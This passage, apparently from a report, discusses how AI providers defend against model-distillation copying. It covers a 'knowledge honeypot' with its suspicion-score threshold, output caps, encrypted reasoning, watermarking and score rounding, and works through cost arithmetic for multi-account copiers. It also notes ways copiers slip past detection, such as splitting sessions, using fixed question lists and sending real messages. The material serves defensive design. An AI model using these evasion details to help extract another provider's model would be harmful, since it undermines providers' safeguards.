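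Charging for blocked requests adds to the harm, since the customer pays and gets nothing. An agent that automatically retries a failed request could run up several charges before its developer notices. A provider can waive the charge for an account's first few blocked requests and still keep most of the deterrent, since a copier who needs thousands of attempts will soon use up the allowance.

### Steering suspects towards useless knowledge

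Dai and Dong's "knowledge honeypot", published in June 2026, gives suspected copiers correct answers but steers their questions toward material not worth copying. It is not a watermark and leaves no mark in the student model for the owner to find.

For each subject, the researchers collected about 1,500 facts of little practical use. In medicine, some concern obsolete ideas such as humoral pathology, the theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. They kept only topics that barely improved a test model trained on them, and linked each to three others. When an account looks suspicious, the system adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to its normal answer. If the copier's program sends a query about that topic, the reply directs it to more of them.

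The system gives each request a suspicion score and starts adding these sentences when the score exceeds 0.6:

$$s = 0.20 + 0.15\,L + 0.15\,K + \min\!\left(0.35,\; 0.7\,\frac{t+1}{B}\right)$$

$L$ is 1 if the request has at least eight tokens, $K$ reflects words such as "explain" or "define", $t$ is the number of requests so far in the session, and $B$ is the copier's assumed budget.

With a budget of 1,000, a question such as "Explain how insulin resistance leads to type 2 diabetes" would cross the threshold after about 140 requests if $K$ is at its maximum of 1. Any question of eight tokens or more would cross it after about 360. A medical student who revises for weeks in one session could therefore trigger it as easily as someone copying the model. But the harm would be mild, because an irrelevant remark about medical history is better than a wrong answer or a ban.

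The honeypot's benefit is also mild. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, it lowered agreement between the two by an average of 6.2% across medicine, finance and law. The copier in the main experiments made between 100 and 2,000 requests and chose new questions from terms in earlier answers. Dai and Dong acknowledge that the honeypot works less well on copiers who ignore the content of the answers, and that splitting requests over several sessions delays its effect. Many distillers arrive with a list of questions, such as 50,000 maths problems, and have no reason to follow the honeypot's suggestions. The honeypot suits a service that answers factual questions in a specialist field better than it suits a general model.

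### A worked choice for three products

A provider might sell a chat application to the public, an interface on which developers build agents with tools, and a classifier that returns the probability that a message is fraudulent. What copiers want and what honest customers can give up differ for each product.

In the chat application, the provider can keep all the reasoning on its own servers and show users a summary. The application manages the conversation, so users don't need to hold an encrypted block. Hardly any of them need token probabilities. The provider should not alter the answers to make them harder to learn from, because many users cannot check them.

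A cap on output tokens would also do little harm here. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for two hours reads about 40,000 tokens, so a limit of 100,000 visible tokens a day would affect few people. A copier who wanted 4 billion tokens in 30 days would need over 1,300 accounts, which would give the provider more accounts to detect. The classifiers should look for attempts to extract reasoning, and a user whose message they block should see why and be able to contest the decision.

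Watermarking is worth having in this product because its answers are long and in ordinary prose, and the law may require a mark anyway. Of these measures, only watermarking could still help if users' conversations end up with a data vendor.

The developer interface needs the most protection because its customers receive code and tool calls that are valuable for training. The provider should return reasoning only in encrypted form, tied to the conversation and the account. It should also scan tool calls for leaked reasoning, as OpenAI does. Developers should get summaries of the reasoning and a full log of the agent's actions for debugging.

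Prevention and monitoring strengthen each other. Suppose a copier wants 800,000 exchanges in a month, each account is limited to 100 a day, and each false identity costs $30. Without monitoring, the copier needs 267 accounts, which cost about $8,000. If the provider bans each account by the end of its first day, the copier needs 8,000 accounts, which cost $240,000. If, in addition, only one request in ten yields usable reasoning, it needs 80,000 accounts, which cost $2.4 million. A copier that needs only the visible code and tool calls would still pay only about $240,000, so the provider should spend most of its effort on finding linked accounts.

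A blocked request should produce a distinct error, so that an honest developer's agent stops instead of retrying. A watermark helps less than in the chat application, because it needs several acceptable outputs to choose between, and a file name or a line of code often has only one correct form.

**The fraud classifier** returns no text, so a text watermark can't be used. The provider should round the scores to whole percentages and return the same score whenever a message is repeated. A bank may legitimately send millions of messages, so the provider has to agree volume limits with each customer. PRADA-style monitoring can help if a copier sends artificial messages designed to find where the decision changes, but it will probably miss a copier who sends real messages.

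The provider could also put a watermark in the scores. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) presents TwinMark, which derives a code from the owner's key and hides it in a statistic that a student model has to reproduce when it imitates a classifier's probabilities. Rounding the scores might erase such a fine pattern, so the provider would have to test rounding and the watermark together.

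If rounding and watermarking don't work together, rounding is the better choice for this product. A rival would probably run its copy inside its own payment system, where the owner couldn't query it to check for the watermark. The decision would be different if rivals sold their classifiers openly, because the owner could then buy access and check.
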